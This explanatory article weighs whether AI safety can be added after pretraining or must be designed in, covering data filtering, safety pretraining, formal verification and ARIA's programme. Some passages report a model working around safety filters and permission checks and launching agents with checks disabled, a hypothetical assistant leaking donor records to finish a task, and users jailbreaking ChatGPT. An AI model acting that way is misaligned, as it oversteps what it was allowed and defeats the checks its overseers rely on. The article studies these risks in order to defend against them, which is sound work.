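# Can safety be added to a pretrained AI model, or must it be built in?

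## What it means to build safety in or to add it later

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train these models in stages. The first stage uses nearly all of the training text and teaches prediction and little else, so at the end of it a model will continue a phishing email as readily as a recipe. Most developers train the model to refuse to help with phishing only after this stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the usual order, although some teams now start earlier.

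Researchers disagree about whether adding safety after pretraining can ever be good enough for foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Critics say that safety learned late stays shallow and that nobody can vouch for it. They point to conventional software, where some teams have used correctness by construction, a method of preventing defects and checking the work at each step of development. Defenders of late training answer that it works well enough to use and that developers can apply it to existing models.

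### How a language model is made

To make a language model, engineers set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), feed it text, and run an algorithm that changes the weights a little whenever the network predicts badly. The model's knowledge and tendencies are stored in these weights, not in rules that someone wrote by hand.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and train the network to predict what remains, which produces a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Developers can work on safety at this stage by choosing what text the model learns from. One method is data filtering, which removes documents on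 a chosen subject, such as virology papers that might help someone misuse biology. This is hard because the same document can be harmful in one context and useful in another. Developers can also add text. The experiments in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) turn the most harmful documents into short dialogues, a request followed by a refusal, which the model learns to predict like any other text.

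Midtraining is, roughly, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected documents, before any training on conversations. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and in practice the stage can overlap with later training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) included instructions and worked reasoning in their model's midtraining data to prepare it for posttraining. Zhao and colleagues use the stage for safety. Their base model answers the same four questions about every prompt, whether it is a maths problem or an attempt to steal someone's login: what is the goal, which facts matter, what could follow from an answer, and how best to respond. The model then writes out its reasoning and an answer, and trains on the outputs that pass a check by a second model.

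Post-training is all later training that shapes behaviour. Developers show the model example answers, train it on comparisons between a better and a worse answer, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Most safety work happens at this stage. The example answers include refusals, and human raters mark down harmful replies. In adversarial training, developers attack the model with trick prompts and then train it to handle them properly. Post-training also includes unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen, from a finished model.

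Developers then put the model inside a product, where they can add safeguards without changing the weights. Filters block harmful requests or replies, monitors look for misuse, and other controls limit which files and websites the model can reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, which the company post-trained toward the values in a written constitution. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

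Pretraining uses far more text than the later stages. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published everything, including the training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and long-document training, and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore accounts for about 0.7% of the text, and only part of that concerns safety. The difference in time is much smaller. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for everything up to the finished base model and about 9 days for post-training, though the 9 days include repeat runs to find good settings.

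### Between the two ends

Safety is fully built in when designers write down the safety requirement first and base the design on it. A pure retrofit adds safety after the system's main construction is finished, for example by putting a filter in front of somebody else's model. Most safety work on language models falls somewhere between these extremes.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) waited until the last 1% of one model's base training to include documents about AI systems behaving well. This could count as building safety in, because the model learned from those documents by predicting text, as in the rest of pretraining, and nobody had yet trained it to hold a conversation. It could also count as adding safety later, because 99% of the base training was already over, and a team could do the same to a base model it had received from someone else.

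Planning makes it even harder to place a measure on the scale between built in and added later. Before pretraining begins, a developer may decide to teach the model refusals in post-training and may design the product's filters. These measures are applied late but are part of the design from the start, so it is more useful to state the stage at which a measure is applied than to argue over whether it is "built in".

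### Behaviour and assurance

People in this debate often conflate two questions. The first is whether a model that learned safety late can behave as safely as one designed for it. The second is whether anyone can justify the same confidence in its safety.

Suppose a charity wants an assistant that answers supporters' questions but never discloses donor records. It first needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, which has to settle details such as whether donors may ask about their own gifts. Suppose the charity allows no exceptions. It could connect a general-purpose model to the donor database, so that staff can use it too, and train it to refuse outsiders' requests for donor records. Or it could build the assistant without a connection to the database and give staff a separate tool.

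Suppose neither version leaks anything for a year, and an auditor asks why next year should be the same. For the unconnected version, the charity can list the systems the assistant can reach, and the auditor can check that list in an afternoon. For the trained version, the charity can provide a log showing no leaks and, say, 10,000 trick requests that all failed. This is real evidence, but it covers only the wordings that somebody thought of. Users can still sometimes get harmful output from current models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in use.

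The auditor is asking for assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a stated safety claim holds. A system can behave well without it. If the charity shows that its trained assistant almost never leaks, it has shown that the assistant behaves well, but the auditor may still lack assurance. A critic who objects that nobody can prove anything about a trained model has not shown that the model leaks.

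Starting early does not solve the problem of assurance either. If the charity's model had been trained on texts about discretion from the first day of pretraining, its discretion would still be encoded in billions of weights, and the auditor would still have to rely on test results.

### What the safety work is for

"Safety" also covers several different targets, and a method that suits one may do little for another.

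One way to make a model safer is to ensure that it lacks knowledge that could cause harm. An assistant that has never seen a donor record, for example, cannot reveal it, however it is asked. Data filtering tries to keep such knowledge out before training, while unlearning tries to remove it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates filtering as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, and describes current unlearning methods as sometimes fragile, with unintended effects on other abilities.

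A model that refuses a request still has the knowledge but declines to share it. For example, it can read the donor file but won't give a stranger an address from it. Zhao and colleagues observe that safety training often concentrates on refusal.

A model's own aims can also lead it to do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose staff ask the assistant to get a newsletter printed, and it emails the whole donor file to the printing firm because that is the quickest way to finish. Anthropic reports roughly similar behaviour in Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to complete a user's task. These cases, together with even rarer ones in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

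Tice and colleagues measure a model's aims with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will follow the developers' goals or the model's own. As Tice and colleagues acknowledge, these choices are hypothetical. A model could pick the right option and still act differently when given real tools.

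There is some evidence that safety training aimed at one target may not improve another. Tice and colleagues gave ordinary safety post-training to the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, and its score on aims got slightly worse. They attribute this to the post-training data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking, but they did not test that explanation. Anthropic made a related point about an earlier pair of products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It expected similar levels of alignment from both because the same underlying model powers them. Fable's extra filters change what a user can get out of the product but not the aims of the underlying model.

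### Three measures

Defect density comes from conventional software. It is the number of defects found per thousand lines of code over a stated period. If users report 12 defects in the first year of a 40,000-line program, then

12 defects ÷ 40 thousand lines = 0.3 defects per thousand lines.

The figure counts defects that somebody found, so a program that few people use can look better than it is.

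Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. If a model complies with 24 requests out of 300, then

24 ÷ 300 = 8%.

A lower rate is better. Zhao and colleagues report that safety midtraining reduced the rate from 30.4% to 8.4% for a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over several sets of requests. The result depends heavily on which requests are tested and on who judges the replies, which in this case is another language model. The rate also doesn't account for needless refusals, so a model that refuses everything, including harmless requests such as those for recipes, gets the best possible score of zero.

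Safety tax covers part of that blind spot. It is the loss of general ability that a safety measure causes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning models as the change in performance, ability after safety training minus ability before, and counts a tax only where the change is negative. A model that scores 49% on general tests before a safety measure and 45% after it gives

45 − 49 = −4, a tax of 4 percentage points.

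Those are the averages that Tice and colleagues report without their documents and with the documents spread throughout pretraining. With the documents added only near the end, the average was 47%, a tax of 2 points. However, they compared separately trained models and could not afford repeat runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

The size of the tax varies widely in other cases. *Safety Tax* (2025), which applied the name to reasoning models, records a drop of about 15 points in reasoning accuracy after a model with 32 billion parameters was trained on a set of direct refusals. Zhao and colleagues found no tax. Their small model's general score rose from 29.8 to 58.6, but their midtraining also taught general tasks, so the gain cannot be attributed to the safety material. Safeguards outside the model can impose a tax too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer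 who blogs as paddo (2026) pointed out that, according to a footnote in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters lowered its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, by 5.1 points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, did not lose those points.

### Three positions

Some researchers want developers to write down what the system must never do, then design it so that they can prove it complies before anyone relies on it. Others would build safety in during pretraining, by choosing and writing the text from which the model first learns. The third approach, which is closest to current practice, is to add safety afterwards, through post-training and safeguards around the finished model, and to keep making repairs as new failures are found.

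## The case for specifying and proving safety before a system exists

The idea of proving a system safe before anyone relies on it comes from software engineering. In 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can reveal bugs in a program but never show that it has none. He wanted programmers to develop a program and the proof of its correctness together. Roderick Chapman, an engineer at the British software firm Praxis, illustrated the limits of testing in his slides *Correctness by Construction* (2005) with the example of commercial aircraft, which aim for no more than one failure in a billion flying hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can establish that figure by testing alone.

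### The Praxis method

Anthony Hall, Chapman and colleagues at Praxis turned this idea into a commercial method. Hall's web page *Correctness by Construction* describes how the method combines careful work on requirements, mathematical specification, systematic design and automatic analysis of code. It reports fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines. Praxis demonstrated the method to the US National Security Agency by rebuilding part of Tokeneer, a system that checks a person's smartcard and fingerprint before opening the door to a secure area.

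*Security by Construction* (Cooper, Widmaier and colleagues, 2004) sets out seven principles behind the method, and *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) shows how the team applied each one.

- "Write right" means using notations that have only one possible reading. The team specified the door station in Z, a notation that uses set theory and logic, with English text alongside. The specification ran to about 100 pages and settled what the station would do before anyone wrote code.
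- "Step, don't leap" means keeping each stage close to the one before, because people make mistakes when they turn a broad description into code in one go. Between specification and code, the team wrote a more detailed design in Z and a plan of the program's modules.
- "Say something once, why say it again?", a line from a Talking Heads song, means giving every document its own job. The detailed design recorded decisions that the specification had left open, such as which of two possible actions takes priority. Repetition makes extra work and can hide the real decisions.
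- "Check here before going there" means checking each step against the previous one before taking the next. The team proved that the specification had the required security properties while the station still existed only on paper.
- "Argue your corner" means writing down why each decision is right. Later reviewers benefit, but the main gain is immediate, because having to justify a choice exposes errors in it.
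- "Screws: use a screwdriver, not a hammer" means matching the check to the property. The team used proof for security properties, for example, and ran the assembled system to find problems in how its parts fitted together.
- "Brains 'R' Us" means that no procedure replaces thought. Cooper and colleagues warn that any process will collapse if people don't apply it intelligently.

The customer cannot learn from a proof whether the specification describes the right system. At the agency, a few people who knew about access control reviewed the specification with one person who was fluent in Z.

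### Why SPARK leaves things out

The team wrote the core of the door station in SPARK, a cut-down version of the programming language Ada, which is common in aviation and defence. Chapman, one of SPARK's designers, starts from the problem that the rules of ordinary languages don't fully define what some programs mean.

Suppose a counter stands at 3. One function adds 1 to the counter, another doubles it, and each returns the new value. A program then sums the two returned values. If the adding function runs first, the values are 4 and 8, and the sum is 12. If the doubling function runs first, they are 6 and 7, and the sum is 13. C, C++ and full Ada do not always fix the order, so the sum depends on the compiler, the program that translates the code for a particular machine.

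This makes the code hard to analyse automatically. If a tool assumes one order, its conclusions may be wrong whenever the compiler uses the other. If it tries both, the number of cases doubles with each such expression, reaching about a million with 20 of them. SPARK bans these expressions. Its tools also catch errors whose effects the language leaves undefined, such as reading a variable before it has a value. Programs with these errors often seem to work most of the time, which gives their developers a false sense of security.

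A SPARK program therefore has the same meaning whichever compiler translates it. Programmers also add annotations, which state formally what each part of the program needs and what it guarantees. The tools can check one part against its annotations before other parts are written, so programmers can run the analysis throughout development. Some checks are compulsory, and with more effort a team can also trace where information flows, or prove that the program will never divide by zero or that it keeps a stated security property. If the charity with the donor records had written its assistant in SPARK, a flow check could show whether any path led from the donor file to a public reply.

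### Chapman's case against analysing finished code

Chapman does not think a team can get the same results by analysing a program after finishing it. How much an analysis can establish depends on how well the developers designed the program, and by then it may be too late to change the design. He sums this up on a slide as "You can't polish dirt!" Finished code also tends to contain the ambiguous constructions that SPARK forbids, because programmers use them without noticing and come to depend on how one compiler interprets them. A team that starts checking at the end must also produce evidence for an inspector separately, instead of collecting it during development.

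The historical evidence in the slides comes from the British military, which had been trying since about the mid-1980s to approve critical software by analysing it after it was written. According to Chapman, these efforts were nearly always slow and expensive, with dubious results, and some failed completely. The example given is the Chinook HC2 helicopter's software.

Chapman's firm sold the alternative, and the slides give no figures for the military's record. They also include a counterexample, Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, which analyses the finished programs that connect Windows to hardware such as printers. Chapman calls it very useful even though it can miss errors and raise false alarms. Analysing finished programs can therefore find many defects. The argument is more convincing as a claim about assurance, because a tool that can miss errors cannot show that none remain.

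### From software to AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws a similar contrast for AI in a London Futurists podcast interview titled *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. Making AI safe means taking a capable machine and then restraining it, whereas making safe AI means choosing a design that is safe in normal operation.

*Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) describes what it calls the standard model, in which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. If people get the objective wrong, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell proposes instead that the machine's only purpose should be to realise human preferences. He argues that such a machine would need no separate rule telling it to preserve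 itself. One formal version is a game in which a person and a machine earn the same reward but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine does best by watching, asking and accepting correction.

Russell's proposal concerns the machine's objective. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, also want proof that the system is safe. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. People could accept a proof from an AI they did not trust, because even a superhuman AI cannot prove a falsehood. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro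 would extend this to chips that run only code with such a proof and to DNA synthesisers that cannot start without a proof of safety.

They expect neural networks to discover useful methods, which AI would then rewrite as conventional code with a proof attached. The most powerful programs in use would be this kind of code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider far too messy to verify easily. People would keep control of the specification. Under this plan, when to add safety to a trained model mostly stops mattering, because people would use the proven code instead of the model.

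### Guaranteed safe AI, with a car as the example

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader programme. Under this programme, the AI can remain a black box and developers can train it in any way, as long as something can prove that its outputs are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI in critical roles to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and they don't think testing can achieve that. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI and outside testers had examined it for months.

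The programme has three parts. A simplified version of the paper's self-driving car example, with invented numbers, shows how they fit together. The car is 20 metres from a pedestrian crossing, and the neural network driving it proposes a speed.

The safety specification, written as mathematics, requires that the car can always stop before the crossing if somebody steps out.

The world model describes what the AI's output would lead to. In this one, the brakes take effect within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The model allows for a pedestrian stepping out at any moment, so it doesn't have to predict what pedestrians will do.

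The verifier checks whether the proposed speed meets the specification in every situation the model allows. For a speed of v metres per second,

longest stopping distance = 0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 5).

At 10 metres per second (36 km/h) this gives 5 + 10 = 15 metres, and the verifier accepts the speed. At 14 metres per second (50 km/h) it gives 7 + 19.6 = 26.6 metres, so the verifier rejects the speed and a simpler backup controller slows the car down. The verifier never needs to inspect the network's internals.

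Now suppose the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. From 36 km/h the car needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres and runs over the crossing. The proof contains no mistake, but it was about a road with better grip. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to the backup in time. They also give a formula for what an imperfect model does to a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

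(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% over 1,000 steps and only 37% over 10,000.

A developer could put a verifier like this around a model that somebody else had already trained. This would add safety to the network after training, but the specification for the whole car could still come before the car is built. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost to fall with repetition, because a developer could check each new model against the same specification.

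### Can anyone specify harm?

Harm in general is harder to specify than a stopping distance, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and many other facts, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a measure that tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises a similar difficulty about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and it is unclear whether a specification should forbid that.

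Proponents usually reply by proposing narrower specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A reader commenting on Dickson's essay complains that the essay attacks a far more demanding proposal. That is only partly fair, because Tegmark and Omohundro did write of biochemical designs that would be "provably safe for humans", and one example in the 2024 paper is a system that rejects any sequence that could help to produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical. A check against a list of known pathogens is much easier to specify, but it would miss any pathogen not on the list.

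Narrow rules also do little to help with a general-purpose assistant, whose users may ask for anything. One commenter asked how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. The pedestrian in the car example was easy to handle because the car only had to stop, but an assistant has to talk to people, and what it says affects what they do.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

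Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the world is not one. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's code would not make its software fail on the way down to Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so verifying the software does not address the other 80%. Proofs about biology are even harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate both for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

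Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be inexact as long as it is true. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature or needing complete data about the starting conditions. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

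That answers the demand for a perfect simulation, but a model loose enough to be true may be too loose to be useful. If the car's designers allowed for ice on every trip, the guarantee would hold on more days, but the fastest speed the verifier could accept 20 metres from the crossing would fall from 43 km/h to 29, even in dry weather. Nobody has shown that a bound both safe and useful exists for a virus or a conversation. Monitoring is still needed because the guarantee holds only while the model is correct, and the monitor checks whether it is. Another commenter, who called the idea "risible", was therefore mistaken to say that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

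The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), had gone further, warning that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate. A more ordinary danger, which also affects conventional software, is misunderstanding the system's environment. According to a figure cited by Barnes and colleagues, 48% of requirements failures come from misunderstandings of the environment or changes in it.

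Even a good proof may not apply to the machine in use. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a synthesiser has the same circuits as the one in the proof, or that a chatbot accessed over the internet is the program its owner verified. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on hardware that reveals tampering, but Dickson thinks people would also have to keep inspecting the machines.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

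Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing this approach since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme originally directed by David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier like the one in the car.

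The plan has changed a good deal. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools with which AI agents can build formal models and proofs. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, writes in the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for uses that involve physical systems because, according to its programme page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

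ARIA's programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme that ran verified software, including the core of an operating system, on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by testers. The proofs took a great deal of skilled labour, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of it. ARIA's programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

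Dickson expected AI to be much more useful for finding proofs than for modelling the world. According to Ammann's plan, as AI takes over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The plan includes tools to help them find edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also lists showing that a proof applies to the system in question as an unsolved problem.

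Private investors are backing similar work on software. Sequent, a London start-up, has raised $2.2 million for a tool that searches for proofs that programs obey their safety rules, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove code safe*. &Truth, a larger company co-founded by Clark Barrett, another author of the 2024 paper, has raised $70 million, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

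Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, broadly welcomes this use of proof, but argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it cannot replace work on the safety of AI models. Conventional code will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using trained models for them, and someone will still have to deal with the risks.

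## The case for building safety in during pretraining

Supporters of safety pretraining regard a model's design as the engineers' choice of training text and network structure. On this view, designing a model to be safe means considering safety when making those choices, and a developer who pretrains on unselected web text and corrects the model afterwards has skipped the design stage.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early experimental case for building safety in during pretraining. Most teams first trained a model to imitate internet text, including insults and leaked phone numbers, and then tried to train out the unwanted behavior. Korbak and colleagues thought this was the wrong order, because large models are slow to forget what they learned in pretraining.

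### Labelling bad text

The team still wanted to keep the bad text, because a model also learns useful things from it. They used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict the markers and sentences together. To generate text, the team began each output with the "good" marker, and the model continued with the sort of text that had followed that marker in training.

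In models with 124 million parameters, this method cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tests. The team also tried the method on personal information and on the style of Python code. Deleting the bad text also worked well, but on those two tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the output, so the results would miss any insult it cannot detect.

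Starting early also worked better than starting late. A model trained with the markers throughout produced about one item of personal information per 770 characters, while one that received feedback only in the second half of training produced about one per 560. These rates are high because the detector counts ordinary names of people and places. The second model also received half as much feedback, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Neither model was secure, since another language model searching for prompts that would cause bad output was still finding worse ones after ten rounds.

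### SafeLM, step by step

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues developed the idea into a complete training method and used it to build SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

The team began by scoring web text for harm from 0 to 5. They had an OpenAI model rate a sample, then trained a small classifier on 10,000 of those ratings. They also scored the text with a larger language model and used the worse of the two scores, because they preferred false alarms to misses.

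Next, a language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. One web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost no comment. In the rewritten version, a parent talks to a child about lynching and the racism behind it. This step produced about 100 billion tokens.

For text that scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. It then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles, which are written like educational web pages and explain why such behaviour is wrong.

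Finally, the team scattered a warning marker through the harmful passages that remained in the training text. When the finished model writes, a program generates several possible continuations at each step and discards the half after which the model is most likely to produce the marker.

The team measured the attack success rate as it changed the pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
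| --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| With warning markers added as well | 8.4% |

Surprisingly, training only on the safest text made the model less safe (second row). Maini and colleagues suggest that the model had not been trained on harmful material and so could not learn how to respond to it. If that is right, cleaning the data alone is a poor way to teach refusal.

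Every model in the table, including the one in the first row with a rate of 38.8%, had the same conventional safety post-training. Immediately afterwards, all their rates were near zero. The differences appeared only after the team trained the models further on school maths problems. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is therefore evidence about how well safety lasts, but it tells us little about how the models behave when nobody trains them again. A separate test before any post-training shows a more direct effect, with the ordinary base model completing 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

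The warning markers also worked better when training included them early. Adding them only in post-training left a rate of about 30%. But the markers depend on the special search procedure, so whoever runs the model has to use it.

Maini and colleagues found no loss of performance on general tests. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, SafeLM did not refuse more often than the ordinary model, although they mention a modest problem with needless refusals in the paper's introduction.

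### Teaching a model to check itself

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that training a model only on safe text would not be enough to make it safe, because the model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They tested this in an artificial world of invented medical facts. For example, a leaflet may warn that drug B causes heart failure. The same fact in reverse answers someone who asks which drug causes heart failure in order to hurt a person.

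Li and colleagues removed every harmful, reversed statement from the training text. Small models trained on the rest still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of attacks in which the attacker wrote the first word of the reply. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 73% to 54%. The researchers designed the experiment so that a harmful answer is one short step from a harmless fact. It therefore does not show how easily a model would fill in the many steps needed to grow a pathogen.

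The proposed alternative is to insert a short safety reflection after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. In each one, a small classifier labels the preceding passage "safe" or "unsafe", and gives the type of harm if it is unsafe. The text ends after an "unsafe" label. The model is trained to predict these labels along with the rest of the text, so it learns to check what it has just written and stop if it is harmful. Post-training uses the same format. In the artificial world, this reduced the 30.6% to 7.6%, with accuracy at 75%.

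The team then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of real web text. It resisted attacks better than SafeLM and better than a model with only conventional safety training. A model trained on the reflections only in post-training recognised 80% of unsafe replies, while the model trained on them since pretraining recognised 91% but raised slightly more false alarms. Starting early helped at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but this advantage shrank quickly as the models grew. Li and colleagues suggest that for larger models it may be enough to add reflections to the later part of pretraining.

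The defence also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a customer trains the model on harmful examples through the developer's own service, the developer can mix in some safety examples and prompt the model to begin with a reflection. Together, these precautions reduced the attack success rate from 79.5% to 7%, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

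The methods so far change how a model responds to dangerous material. Filtering aims to keep the model ignorant of it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on filtered text, and gave both a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

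(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 67%.

The filter therefore removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, science and general knowledge. This is modest evidence because most of the detectable knowledge remained, and the unfiltered model had little to begin with, scoring only 8.7 points better than guessing.

Choosing a filter was also hard. The team had no labelled examples of dangerous documents, so it compared filters on AI-written documents. A large model following written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training corpus. The team instead used a small, specially trained classifier and tried adding the large model as a second check. On real text, the filter with the extra check slightly increased the hazardous knowledge of the model being trained, and the small classifier alone did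 better.

A developer who filters whole documents must keep or discard an entire article about indoor farming, even if only one sentence mentions *E. coli*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the filtered tokens stay in the text but the model is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank replaces them. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

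The largest model trained with token filtering, which blanks out individual medical tokens, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was less effective, with a model matching an ordinary one trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering only slightly weakened their performance in biology.

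Rathi and Radford also tested the objection that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it. After the same refusal training, the model with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. They explain that the model only has to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar. Recognising an insult made of everyday words is a different task, which may be why SafeLM did worse when trained on clean text alone. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

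### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

If a developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, every user gets a model without that knowledge, including the vaccine researcher who needs the virology. The developer could train a second model on the full text, but pretraining is too expensive to repeat for every type of customer. It would be cheaper to train one model with the dangerous knowledge confined to a known part, then delete that part for most users.

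*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to control which part of a network learns from which training text. Normally, for each piece of text, the training algorithm calculates an adjustment to every weight, together called the gradient, and applies them all. In gradient routing, it blocks some of the adjustments, depending on the text.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed what the model learned from the word "California" into a single channel of the network. After training, that channel was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words there. They call this effect absorption. It is useful because developers cannot label every dangerous document. If a filter misses one, the whole model learns from it. With routing, an unlabelled document should still mainly change the part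 of the network that already handles its subject.

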